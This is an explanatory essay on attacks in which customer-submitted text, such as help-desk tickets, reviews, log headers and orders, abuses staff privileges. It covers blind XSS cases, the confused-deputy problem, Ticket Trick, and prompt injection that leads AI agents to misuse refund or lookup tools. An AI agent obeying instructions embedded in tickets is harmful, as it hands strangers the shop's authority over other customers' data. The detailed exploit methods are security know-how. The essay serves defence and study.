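# Attacks on internal staff tools through customer-submitted content, and what they imply for AI agents

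## How text from customers reaches privileged staff tools

Companies that deal with the public receive a lot of text from strangers, and their employees read much of it. Support staff read complaints, moderators read reviews, and engineers read the logs that web servers keep of their visitors. The software that displays this text usually also lets employees act on it, such as by refunding an order, deleting a post, or restarting a server. Attackers have exploited this for more than twenty years by submitting text that does more than inform the employee who opens it. Companies now also give this text to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through connected software, and some of these agents have the same powers as the staff.

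### One shop and its staff tools

Kettle & Crane is a fictional online shop that sells teapots through a public website. Its employees use internal tools, including a help desk for customers' messages, a queue where product reviews wait for approval, and a dashboard that displays the web server's log. A customer, Nora Lind, buys a teapot that arrives with a cracked lid. She fills in the contact form and posts a two-star review that evening.

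The contact form stores Nora's message in the shop's database. The next morning, the help desk displays it, with her name and order history, to a support worker who can issue refunds, change delivery addresses and open any other customer's account. Her review appears in the moderation queue under the display name she chose when she signed up, and the moderator can publish it, delete it or suspend her. The shop's log also has a line for every page she opened, with a description of her browser. When the contact form crashed on her first attempt, the shop's software copied her name and half her message into an error entry. An engineer reads that entry on the dashboard, which also lets the engineer restart the service and view the settings that hold the shop's passwords for other systems.

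All of these are operator tools, meaning internal software that staff use to serve customers or run the service. The privilege of an account, program or agent is what it may read, change or send. Nora's privilege covers her own orders, while the support worker's covers everybody's. The pattern is common in larger web businesses. In *Dancer in the Dark*, a study of security flaws in internal web systems, Kirchner, Möller and colleagues (2025) list administration, monitoring, visitor statistics and back-office work as typical uses. They add that only privileged users visit such pages, and that the pages may have had less security attention because designers didn't include them when assessing what an attacker could reach.

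### What Nora wrote and what her browser sent

Customer-submitted content is any text or file that an outsider can place in a company's systems. It includes the message and review that Nora knows she wrote, as well as information her browser sent without her knowledge. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2022 standard for web requests, says a browser should describe itself in every request unless someone has configured it not to. Servers log this description because it helps them trace compatibility problems, work around the limits of particular browsers and count which browsers visitors use.

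A log line mixes facts that the server established with information that it merely received. Apache's *Log Files*, a manual page for an older version of the Apache web server, describes one commonly used format. The server itself supplies the time, the outcome of the request and the size of the reply. It also observes a network address, though that may belong to an intermediary rather than the visitor's machine. The visitor's software supplies the requested page, the page the visitor reportedly came from and the browser's description of itself. The manual warns against trusting the username when the server has refused the request for lack of a login, because the visitor has not yet proved who they are. It also warns that log files may hold text straight from the client "without escaping", which means without converting special characters into harmless equivalents.

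These fields are incidental only when the customer is honest. The sender's software composes them, so a dishonest customer can write them as deliberately as Nora wrote her review. They differ from tickets mostly in what the staff expect. Everyone at Kettle & Crane knows that strangers write the tickets, but an engineer looking at a dashboard full of timestamps and status codes may well think of it as the shop's own record.

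### Where trust changes

On its way to the support worker's screen, Nora's text passes from a part of the system where anyone may write to one where only employees may act. Security engineers call the line between these parts a trust boundary. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines it as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. The document advises that a system may need to treat data crossing the boundary as untrusted, and validate or block it. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon adds that software components cannot set the level of trust for one another. Whoever deploys the application has to decide where the boundaries are.

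Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* reports that some learners got stuck on the word "trust", and drops it. The same post observes that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should apply there, and for the machinery that enforces the policy. At Kettle & Crane, the location is the passage from the contact form to the help desk. The policy is that staff may read what Nora wrote and decide what to do about it, but her text may not trigger any action by itself. Things go wrong in the machinery. The shop's firewall keeps Nora from opening the help desk, but it must let her message through for the help desk to be useful. Some other mechanism has to keep the text from triggering actions after it arrives, which is easy to forget when there is already a firewall.

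### How a browser can take text for code

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, text in which certain characters separate headings, links, images and small programs from the words to be displayed. When the support worker opens Nora's ticket, the help desk builds such a page by inserting her message into a template written by the shop's developers. The browser receives a single document with no record of which parts came from the developers and which from Nora, so it uses only the characters to identify programs. If her message contains the characters that mark a program, and the help desk inserted them unchanged, the browser runs the program.

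In cross-site scripting, or XSS, text from one person runs as code in another person's browser. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, a reference page for web developers, this can happen when a site accepts input that an attacker could have crafted and includes it in a page without making sure that it cannot execute. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for XSS in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, also attributes the fault to not neutralising the input before it goes into a page. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's textbook chapter *Cross Site Scripting* (2025) gives the example of a customer review that is stored in a database and runs as code when a different user opens the page.

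The harm depends on who opens the page. According to MDN, the injected code can do anything the site's own code can do, including sending requests with the viewer's credentials. If another shopper opens the page, that exposes one shopper's account, but if the support worker opens it, the code could use her access to issue refunds and open accounts, and the shop's records would show her doing it. XSS that takes effect on an internal page the attacker cannot see is called blind XSS.

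The help desk can prevent this because HTML has a fixed grammar. Before inserting Nora's message, it can convert each reserved character into a code that the browser displays as that character and never treats as markup. The support worker then sees exactly what Nora typed. In practice, developers miss some of the places that need this protection. Kirchner and colleagues note that a page can mix HTML with several other languages, each with its own rules, so the protection has to suit the exact spot where the text goes.

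### How a language model reads a ticket

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose Kettle & Crane wants one to summarise tickets. The developers write instructions in ordinary English, known as a system prompt. Their software adds Nora's message and sends the combined text to the model. In its guide to attacks on machine-learning systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many security weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the distinction between data and instructions does not exist inside the model, where "there is only ever 'next token'".

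David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line addressed to the model in a CV, and the model follows it as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to assess.

XSS and prompt injection have the same root, as David C acknowledges, but converting reserved characters, the remedy for XSS, does not stop prompt injection because an instruction in plain English contains none. Support tickets make this worse because they consist largely of requests. If Nora asks for a replacement lid to be sent to her office, a useful system should act on that within the shop's rules, so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would also remove her request. Developers can label the customer's text as data and train models to give the system prompt priority, and David C agrees that such measures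 make injection harder. But he regards them as an overlay on a technology that does not itself separate instructions from data, and he wrote in December 2025 that it was quite possible nobody would ever close the gap completely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also finds no reliable mechanism that preserves the boundary between instructions and data, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's input as a combination of the two without an enforced boundary.

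### From reading to acting

A model that only summarises can mislead the support worker, but an AI agent can also act. NIST describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes what the model produces, and feeds the results into the next prompt. At Kettle & Crane, the software would send the model its instructions, Nora's ticket and a list of available functions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model would reply with a tool call, which names a function and fills in the details, here the order lookup and Nora's order number. A "tool" in this sense is a single function, much smaller than an operator tool like the help desk. The software would then run the lookup under the shop's own credentials, add the result to the text and prompt the model again, repeating this cycle until the model writes a reply to Nora or calls the refund function.

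The model names a function but does not run it. The agent's privilege consists of the functions on that list and the credentials they use, both of which the shop chooses. If Nora's text can determine which function the model names, she can use that privilege. The agent is then what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority at the direction of someone who lacks it.

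An agent can fill several roles in the shop. It may replace the support worker and settle tickets alone. It may draft replies and propose refunds for her to approve, in which case she sees the proposal but perhaps not the sentence in the ticket that led to it. Or it may run in the background, sorting reviews overnight or reading the log for signs of trouble, with nobody watching when the text arrives.

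NIST distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in material the model will read while serving someone else, and the primary user is often the one harmed. If Nora tries to talk the chatbot on Kettle & Crane's public site out of its rules, the injection is direct. It is indirect if she puts the same words in a ticket that an agent reads for a support worker. An agent that has replaced the support worker is harder to classify, since it answers Nora but works for the shop. For staff tools, the classification depends on whom the agent serves when it reads the text, and it reads tickets, reviews and log lines for the shop.

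*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page has the right to decide what it contains, but that right does not extend to directing an agent that reads it. Similarly, Nora is entitled to fill in the contact form however she wants, but this does not give her authority over the refund function.

### A lie is not an injection

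Suppose Nora's teapot arrived undamaged, but she writes to say that the parcel never came, and the shop refunds her. This is fraud under section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* because she dishonestly made a statement she knew was untrue, intending to gain by it. It is fraud whether a support worker or an agent handled the claim, because the Act covers false statements submitted to a system "with or without human intervention".

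If Nora falsely says her parcel went missing and the agent refunds her, she has lied but has not injected anything. The shop asked what happened to her parcel, and the agent treated her answer as a customer's account of a delivery, as the shop intended. One way to test a doubtful case is to imagine that every statement in the message is true, and ask whether the shop's own rules would then lead to the same action. A refund would be correct if the parcel really had gone missing, so the problem is that her claim was false. If the message instead causes the agent to send Nora another customer's address, nothing about her parcel could justify that action. The agent must have taken part of her text for an instruction, the mistake that *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* identifies as central to instruction injection.

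The line between lying to an agent and prompt injection is not sharp, and the two can look identical from outside. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving something away, and says that a third party "misleads" the model. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker who acts for an employer while outsiders try to mislead them. The comparison has some merit. Suppose Nora falsely writes that a manager has already approved her refund. If the agent weighs this as a customer's claim and believes it, she has lied successfully. If the agent treats the sentence as though the manager had entered it, that is closer to injection, because her text has passed for something from inside the shop.

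Kettle & Crane can catch the lie about the parcel by checking the courier's delivery record, but checking facts helps much less against an injected instruction, which may not make any factual claim. OpenAI recommends limiting what the agent can do so that successful manipulation causes little damage, which applies to both kinds of attack.

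## Blind cross-site scripting in admin panels

Attackers used blind XSS to misuse the access of human staff long before shops had AI agents to mislead. Researchers have tested many popular websites for this flaw, and criminals have used it to steal payment card details from online shops.

### What the attacker can see

Suppose Kettle & Crane's search page repeats a visitor's search term without encoding it. An attacker can enter a term, look at the resulting page, and try a different term. Security engineers call this reflected XSS because the site sends the text straight back to whoever made the request. To harm someone else, the attacker has to get that person to make the request, usually by following a prepared link.

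In stored XSS, the site saves text submitted by an attacker and later shows it to other people. For example, a customer review might run as code in other shoppers' browsers. The attacker can also open the review page and see how the site's software handled the text.

Blind XSS is stored XSS on a page that the attacker can't open, such as a help desk page. This makes it harder to exploit, because whether text can run as code depends on exactly where it lands in the page, and the attacker doesn't know where that is. A failed attempt doesn't help either, as Kirchner and colleagues point out. The attacker gets a signal only if an attempt succeeds, so they can't tell whether the software altered the text, the text landed somewhere it couldn't run, or nobody opened the page.

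The company's own testers have a similar problem, because automated methods for finding XSS need either the application's code or a visible response from it. A scanner that fills in Kettle & Crane's contact form gets a thank-you page and finds nothing wrong. The testers could log in to the help desk and look, but they would have to know every internal page where the message might end up, including pages in tools that another team bought. When Kirchner and colleagues reported flaws to website operators, two operators asked for a retest after the repair, which suggests they had no good way of checking it themselves.

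### A test of popular websites

At the USENIX Security symposium in 2024, Kirchner and colleagues presented what they describe as the first comprehensive study of blind XSS. They could not see where their text would land, so they needed test strings that would run in many different places. They generated these with a search method best known from chess and Go programs, scoring each candidate on a public collection of deliberately vulnerable pages. Seven strings together covered the whole collection. The researchers then tried the seven on XSS flaws in the public pages of popular sites, where they could compare them with the established method, which tailors each test to the place where the text lands. Their strings triggered 147 flaws and the tailored tests 145, so weak test strings probably don't explain why the main study found few internal flaws.

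For the main study, the researchers took the 100,000 most popular websites in an October 2022 ranking. They put the strings in web addresses, forms, and request headers, such as the one that identifies the browser. Each submission had its own identifier. If a string ran anywhere, it sent its identifier to the researchers' server, along with the title and address of the page it was on. The researchers monitored the server for these reports for at least two months after each submission.

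Reports came back from tests of 28 sites. Seven involved ordinary stored XSS. In three more, the text ran hours or days after the test in an unrelated online tool, such as one for decoding web addresses, presumably because somebody had noticed a strange entry and pasted it there to find out what it was. The other 18 were internal systems. The researchers could reach flaws in two of these through both headers and web addresses, and counting each route separately brings the total to 20.

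| Where the researchers put the text | Submissions | Flaws found | Submissions per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request headers | about 1.9 million | 10 | about 190,000 |
| Web addresses | about 954,000 | 9 | about 106,000 |
| Forms | about 170,000 | 1 | about 170,000 |

Only one flaw came through a form. Kirchner and colleagues offer two possible reasons: they submitted far fewer forms, and developers may take more care with forms because they expect strangers to fill them in. The first reason could explain the whole difference between forms and headers, since both produced flaws at about the same rate per submission, although a single flaw is too few to compare rates with any confidence.

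The affected systems included administration panels, visitor statistics and a list of recent referring pages. One was an installation of Splunk, a platform for searching logs. Two of the websites had the flaw in NetWitness, which security teams use to monitor networks for attacks, so the people most likely to investigate a suspicious request were exposed when they did so. Judging by their file names, three other affected pages were reports of traffic that some defence had already blocked. A later section covers the longer history of such attacks on log viewers.

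Some strings ran within seconds, probably because an automated process had opened the page. Others ran only when a person opened it, which took up to ten days. The median delay was about six hours. Delays make the cause harder to trace, since a support worker whose account starts behaving oddly on Friday may have opened a ticket that arrived the previous week.

The researchers notified everyone affected. About 19% replied, all positively, and all of them were trying to fix the flaw.

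### Why the true number is probably higher

Twenty flaws is a lower bound because the test couldn't find every flaw. The researchers tested headers and web addresses only on each site's landing page. They also dropped more than half the forms they found, partly to avoid duplicates and partly to avoid sites that show visitors' input back to them. They put the same string in every field of the remaining forms, so a form that required a valid email address would probably have rejected it. The test also couldn't detect flaws in internal systems with no outside internet connection, because those systems couldn't send a signal back to the researchers.

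The totals also suggest that the tests reached fewer than 100,000 sites. Testing seven strings in each of four headers takes 28 submissions per site, so 1.9 million header submissions would cover about 68,000 sites. The figures for web addresses give the same result. The two-month limit matters less. The slowest report arrived after ten days, so a longer wait would probably have added little.

Kirchner and colleagues take the result as a sign that blind XSS is rare. This seems fair for the flaws their test could reach, since 18 of 100,000 sites is about one in 5,600. But a crawler that follows links and fills every field with the same text is unlikely to complete a purchase or open a proper support ticket, which are the routes criminals have used.

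### Testing without permission

The researchers did not ask the websites' operators for consent. They discussed the decision in detail with their ethics board, which approved it, but they still call the approach "ethically problematic" and warn others not to treat it as a template. They had considered auditing open-source software, building simulated systems in a laboratory, and running a small study with operators who agreed to take part. Audits and simulations would not have captured how real companies set up their internal systems. The researchers decided against the small study because the flaw seemed rare and nobody knew how common it was.

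The researchers also had reservations about the data they collected. The title or address of an internal page can contain a password or other confidential information, though none they received contained personal data. They suggest that future researchers collect less at first and ask the affected operators for the rest, although few may reply. One internet company twice raised concerns about suspicious traffic, and the researchers excluded its sites from later visits. Nobody reported any damage, but the researchers say a good outcome cannot justify the decision in hindsight.

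### The Mirasvit help desk

Attackers sometimes know in advance where their text will appear in an admin panel they have never seen. A company called Mirasvit sold a help desk add-on for Magento, which is software for running online shops. In September 2017, researchers published a flaw in the help desk, and Mirasvit fixed it the same month. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2017-14321* (2017), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw allowed code in a customer's name or a ticket's subject to run in the administrative interface. Every shop that used the product without updating it had the same weakness in the same place.

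*Hackers breached Magento through helpdesk* (2017), by Sansec, a security company that specialises in online shops, describes an attack in use by December of that year. Attackers submitted helpdesk tickets that looked like a sales pitch from a web designer. The sender's details contained code, which ran when a support worker opened the ticket. Using the worker's access, the code added malware to the footer of the shop's public pages. The malware ran in shoppers' browsers, copied their payment details as they typed, and sent the details abroad.

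Sansec notes that strong passwords, two-factor authentication, a private network connection and limits on which network addresses could reach the staff pages would not have blocked the attack. Those measures control who can log in, and the support worker was already logged in. Security Boulevard's *Hackers Infect Magento Shops With Malware Through Extension Flaw* (2017) adds that the workers who opened these tickets had privileged accounts. The attack would have done less damage in a shop where support staff could answer tickets but not change the website.

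The flaw's official severity rating gave little warning of this. INCIBE lists it as medium, with a score of 5.4 out of 10, and as low on an older scale. The score is meant to apply wherever the product is installed, so it leaves out what a support worker at a particular shop can change. A merchant who dealt with the highest scores first would have had little reason to hurry with this update, which was available about three months before Sansec reported the attacks.

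### Hostile orders in Japan

In 2019, the security company Trend Micro began tracking a criminal campaign that it calls Water Pamola. The attackers first sent emails with malicious attachments to online shops in Japan, Australia and Europe. From early 2020, according to Trend Micro's *Water Pamola Attacked Online Shops Via Malicious Orders*, the victims were mainly in Japan and the attackers placed orders instead of sending emails. One shop administrator asked on a forum about an order that had code where the customer's address or company name should have been.

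These orders could work against any management panel with an XSS flaw, whatever product the shop used. The code ran when an employee opened the order. Some versions sent the attackers a copy of the management page, so one successful order could show them a panel they had not been able to see. Trend Micro says this usually happened at an early stage and let them design later code for that particular shop.

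At some shops, the later code tried to use the employee's permissions to install a backdoor on the website. At others, it needed the employee to act, so it displayed either a fake login form to collect a password or a message that Flash Player was out of date, with a link to malware that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. These tricks could work even on an employee with few permissions in the shop's system.

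Trend Micro has limited evidence of actual theft. At least one shop that Water Pamola had attacked later disclosed a possible leak of customers' card numbers and security codes, but Trend Micro says only that the leak might be connected. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, has firmer evidence from similar cases it handled. Its *Attack Exploiting XSS Vulnerability in E-commerce Websites* (2021) reports that the attackers stole administrators' passwords, then added code to the shops' login and payment pages to collect customers' passwords and card details. They had adapted this code to each shop's payment service.

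The campaign was still going on in July 2021, more than a year after the hostile orders began. JPCERT/CC also warns that a plugin can make a shop vulnerable even if the shop's main software has no flaw. A merchant who keeps the main software up to date may therefore still be at risk.

### Help desks in 2025 and 2026

Help-desk software still has flaws of this kind. In August 2025, the company behind Zammad, an open-source help desk, reported in *ZAA-2025-06* (2025) that several parts of the interface displayed data without encoding it correctly. The company rated the flaw as low severity because a second defence, a content security policy, stopped any code from running. The advisory does not specify whether customers could supply the data. A later flaw in Zammad did involve ticket messages. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-34718* (2026), the software failed to remove certain dangerous links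 from these messages before storing them, but the same defence prevented harm.

NVD's *CVE-2026-38444*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a version of the help desk osTicket that stored the display name of an email's sender without making it safe. Attackers had used almost the same field against Mirasvit's customers nine years earlier. OSV's *CVE-2026-38446* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a similar problem with message titles, which several staff pages displayed without encoding. OSV's *CVE-2026-36214* (2026) describes a third flaw, in osTicket versions going back to 1.10, that let outsiders run code in the sessions of support workers or administrators. These records document the flaws but do not report that anyone used them against a real company.

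The ratings are still a poor guide to the danger. In March 2026, a flaw in the help desk FreeScout received a score of 9.3 (critical), while the flaw in osTicket's message titles received 6.1 (medium). In both cases, the assessors assumed that a stranger without an account could send the text over the internet and that somebody had to open it. The scores differ only because the assessors expected the code to do different amounts of damage, which in practice depends heavily on what the person who opens the message has permission to do.

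### Encoding text where it appears

The main remedy is to convert HTML's reserved characters, as the help desk could do with Nora's message. Developers call this output encoding because the software does it when it puts the text on a page.

Shops do better to encode customer text when they build a page than when the text arrives, because the right encoding depends on where the text will appear. Suppose a customer's company is called Lind & Daughters. HTML reserves the ampersand, so a shop that encoded the name on arrival would store a code in its place and print that code on the parcel label. The help desk might also use the name in a heading, in a link and inside a small program on the page, each of which needs a different encoding. Developers can choose the right one in the software that builds the page, where they can see how the name is used. The contact form's developers could not easily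 foresee everywhere its text might appear, given that Kirchner and colleagues found the text they submitted in everything from visitor statistics to reports of blocked traffic.

Another approach is to search the text for anything that looks like code and remove it. This is fragile because there are many ways to write the same code. The developers of Znuny, a help desk descended from OTRS, tried it for a reflected XSS flaw. Znuny's *ZSA-2026-09* (2026) reports that attackers could get past the first fix by disguising the code, so a second fix was needed.

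A help desk may display customers' text in hundreds of places, and a developer has to remember to encode it correctly in each one. Many web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, therefore encode text by default. Developers must explicitly choose to insert text unchanged, so if they forget about encoding, the text is still encoded.

FreeScout shows how such a default can fail. It uses the Laravel framework, which has a special notation for inserting text unchanged. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32754* (2026), FreeScout's developers used this notation for the text of incoming emails in notifications to staff. Help desks have an understandable reason to do this, because customers' emails often contain bold text, links and tables, and full encoding would show support workers the underlying markup instead. To keep the formatting safely, the software has to let some markup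 through and remove the rest, the step that went wrong in Zammad's ticket messages. A safe default still helps, because a reviewer can search for the notation and check each exception.

Google has gone further and made exceptions difficult to write. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), by Google engineers Pei Wang, Julian Bangert and Christoph Kern, describes how the company replaced the browser functions most prone to XSS with versions that encode or check the text they receive. An automatic check rejects code that uses the original functions. The system covered the work of tens of thousands of engineers, and XSS flaws in Google's code became less common over two years. The engineers were assessing their own employer's programme, and a small help-desk vendor could not easily copy all of it. Still, their result suggests that safe defaults work at a very large scale if developers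 cannot casually bypass them.

### A second barrier in the browser

A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to tell the browser where the page's scripts may come from. Under a strict policy, the browser refuses to run any other code, including code that an attacker has inserted in the page. Sansec recommended such a policy to Magento merchants after the Mirasvit attacks, in which the inserted code came from an outside server. Zammad's two flaws are better evidence that the method works, since in both cases the encoding or filtering failed and the policy prevented the harm.

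The policy a help desk sends with its web pages only limits what the browser will run. An attacker's markup remains on the page and can still change what the support worker sees. The record of FreeScout's flaw lists phishing and tracking among the things an attacker could do with markup alone. FreeScout also put the customer's text in emails to support staff, and email programs do not apply that policy. Whether code could run there depended on the support worker's email program.

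## Support tickets that borrow the company's authority

Some attacks on help desks involve no code, so neither encoding nor a content security policy would stop them. The attacker sends an ordinary message and the help desk handles it as designed, but the attacker gets something that only the company was entitled to give. Programmers call a help desk that does this a confused deputy. The term dates from 1988, when a programmer described how a company lost its billing records.

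### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper by the software architect Norm Hardy. It describes events from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file where the compiler would write its debugging notes. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it let the compiler write to the directory that held both the statistics file and the billing records.

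One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its notes there. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the notes overwrote the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds fault with each. Tymshare could have stopped the compiler from writing outside the customer's own directory, but customers sometimes had good reason to write elsewhere. It could have blocked the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added one. Hardy argues that the code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. To notice the problem, Tymshare would have had to examine every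 situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's explanation was that the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare authorised it to write statistics and the customer authorised it to write notes, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. Under that design, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer didn't have.

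In XSS, such as the attack on Mirasvit's help desk, a browser mistakenly runs text as code. The Tymshare compiler, however, correctly treated a file name as a file name and did what its programmers had built it to do.

### Ticket Trick

Suppose the staff of Kettle & Crane use Slack, a workplace chat service. To avoid inviting each new employee, the shop lets anyone with an email address at its domain join. Slack sends a link to that address, and whoever opens the link can join. This is safe only if outsiders can't read mail sent to the shop's domain. The help desk also receives mail at that domain, and it shows some of that mail to customers.

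In 2017, the Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found that this combination exposed many companies, and called the attack Ticket Trick. He began with GitLab, a host for software projects that gave users personal gitlab.com addresses for reporting problems in a project by email. Each message appeared in the user's own project. When De Ceukelaire gave Slack such an address, Slack emailed it a link meant for a GitLab employee, and the link appeared in his project. He told GitLab in his report, *Ability to abuse GitLab email issue creation for service verification*, written as intidc (2017), that he had deleted his new Slack account immediately and had not read any of the channels. GitLab's record of the report rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

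Companies with a single support address could have the same problem. According to SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws*, many of them let people register on the support site with any email address, without verifying it, and then showed them every ticket sent from that address. An outsider could register with an online service's address and read the messages that service had sent to the help desk, including links that confirmed new accounts. Some companies had also used the support address to open social media accounts, so the tickets could include password reset links for those accounts.

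Hardy's analysis fits these cases with one change. Tymshare itself had given the compiler the permission that caused the damage, whereas GitLab's issue tracker gained its extra authority from a setting in Slack, another company's product, that let anyone with a gitlab.com address join GitLab's team. A programmer could have read every line of the issue tracker's code without finding a mistake, which may be why the flaw lasted. De Ceukelaire told SecurityWeek that it had existed for years on hundreds of websites that security professionals had examined, and that as far as he knew nobody had found it.

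SecurityWeek reports that he broke into dozens of organisations and believed that hundreds could be vulnerable, so the headline of The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017) may overstate the number. He told De Cremer (2017), in *Hello from the other side. Interview with a bug bounty hunter*, that the flaw had earned him more than $20,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security problems. The Next Web also reports that half of the support applications he examined had the same basic weakness. He found no sign that anyone had used it before him. This is fairly good evidence that no one had done so at the companies he tested, since only one person can register a given address with a service, and an earlier attacker would already have registered it.

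Access to a company's chat was useful to an attacker. De Ceukelaire told SecurityWeek that employees had pasted passwords, company secrets and customers' information into channels that everyone on the team could read.

### How the companies responded in 2017

GitLab quickly made its Slack team invite-only. That protected the chat, but as De Ceukelaire had pointed out in his report, an attacker could still use a gitlab.com address to join any other service that trusted the domain. He recommended moving ticket addresses to a separate subdomain. In March 2018, eleven months after his report, GitLab (2018) announced that it would do so and would reject mail to the old addresses from the end of April.

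Vimeo, a video site whose Slack team he had also entered, paid him $2,000. Slack paid him a bounty at its highest severity level, although the flaw was not in Slack's own systems, according to both news reports. Slack also began sending its confirmation emails from addresses that outsiders couldn't predict, so an attacker could no longer read them by registering on a support site under Slack's address. The change protected many companies that had never heard of the problem, but not companies like GitLab, whose users received the mail directly.

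Microsoft, which owned the chat service Yammer, told The Next Web that the technique was "not a security vulnerability" because the attacker first had to compromise an account. But De Ceukelaire compromised no account at GitLab. GitLab had given him the address, and he used it to receive mail, as any user might.

### A report that was out of scope

Seven years later, a 15-year-old who publishes as daniel found another way for outsiders to read tickets, in Zendesk, a help desk service that many large companies use. Those companies' customers could add people to a support conversation by copying them on an email. NVD's *CVE-2024-49193 Detail* (2024) attributes the flaw partly to this feature and partly to weak checks for forged senders. If an attacker's email appeared to come from the customer, Zendesk could treat it as the customer's request to add the attacker to the ticket, and show the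 attacker the whole history.

This case is closer to Hardy's compiler than Ticket Trick was. Zendesk had the authority to give new readers access to a ticket, but was supposed to use it only when the customer asked. It used that authority for a stranger because a message had the customer's name on it.

The report went through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for others and sorts the incoming reports. A week later, HackerOne's staff rejected it because it relied on email spoofing (forging the sender's address), which Zendesk's programme listed as out of scope. The teenager asked for someone at Zendesk to look at it and was refused again a few days later. The rule is probably sensible, since anyone can forge a sender's address and a report that shows only this is of little use. But this report was about how Zendesk handled forged messages, which Zendesk could change. One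 commenter on daniel's write-up argues that HackerOne misread the rules, which denied a reward for spoofing alone but did not forbid researchers to use it to demonstrate something worse.

He then read about Ticket Trick and found that his flaw could make it work again. Slack had since begun to accept logins through accounts at other companies, and the confirmation emails for some of those accounts lacked the protection that Slack had added to its own. He used this to enter companies' Slack teams and spent about a week reporting it to them individually. Some immediately switched off the feature for copying people into tickets, while others told him that the problem was Zendesk's. The companies paid him more than $50,000 in total. He says the flaw affected over half of the Fortune 500 but gives no count to support this. He also says, more specifically, that he reproduced the attack at hundreds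 of companies.

Zendesk then reopened the report, asked him to keep it confidential and confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024, two months after he had submitted it. According to the explanation he quotes, Zendesk had two spam filters, and one had given the forged emails very high scores, but Zendesk wasn't using that filter's scores here. It started using them whenever an email joined an existing ticket, and held back some of the confirmation emails. These changes make forgery harder, but they still rely on judging whether a message looks suspicious. Nothing in the explanation suggests that Zendesk began asking customers to confirm that they wanted to share a ticket.

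He received no reward from Zendesk. In its public reply, Zendesk said that he had broken the programme's rules by contacting other companies before the repair, and that it had no evidence of malicious use. The rule reduces the risk of a leak, because each additional person who knows of an open flaw could reveal it. But he contacted the companies after two rejections, and his warnings were useful because the companies could protect themselves by changing a setting. Zendesk also advised its customers to put their support addresses on a subdomain, as De Ceukelaire had advised GitLab in 2017.

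### Unwanted mail from real companies

Help desks usually send an email confirming that they have received a ticket. When Nora Lind submits a complaint through Kettle & Crane's contact form, the confirmation includes the subject she typed. If the shop does not check that the address on the form is hers, she could enter a stranger's address instead, and the shop would send her words to that person.

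In October 2025, attackers caused the help desks of hundreds of companies that used Zendesk to send the security journalist Brian Krebs thousands of ticket confirmations within a few hours (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The companies included Discord, Tinder, NordVPN and The Washington Post. The emails came from the companies' own domains, and their subject lines included insults against Krebs and warnings of a supposed police investigation.

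Zendesk told him that these companies had chosen to accept tickets from anonymous users, sometimes for business reasons. It said it recommended accepting tickets only from verified users. It acknowledged that attackers had used its systems against him in a "many-against-one manner". Zendesk limits how fast anyone can create tickets, but the limits did not prevent the flood. In a notice to customers, Zendesk wrote that the abuse was "not a Zendesk vulnerability" and called it a possible side effect of the setting that allows anonymous tickets. The notice recommended accepting tickets only from users the company had added, and removing from the automatic reply any text that repeats what the sender wrote.

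Moore (2004) had already warned, in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, that people could use automatic replies to "launder or amplify abusive messages". The same standard recommends repeating the original message's subject line in the reply, to help honest senders recognise it. It covers replies to email, not web forms, but the attackers Krebs describes also relied on the subject line being repeated.

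### Who has spoken?

When The Washington Post's help desk emails Krebs a stranger's insult, it is not obvious whose statement the email is. The newspaper's system composed and sent it, but nobody at the newspaper wrote the insult or chose to send it to him.

Email standards offer a partial answer. They originally provided one field for a message's author and another for whoever sent it on the author's behalf, and allowed software to omit the second when the two were the same. Crocker (2021), in *Email Author Header Field*, explains that mailing lists later began putting their own address in the author field because receiving systems had become strict about forgeries and were rejecting the lists' mail. The "From" field that readers see now often identifies whoever handled the message. Crocker proposed a separate field to preserve the author's name, but that would not solve the help desk problem,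 because a single help desk email combines the company's template with the attacker's subject line.

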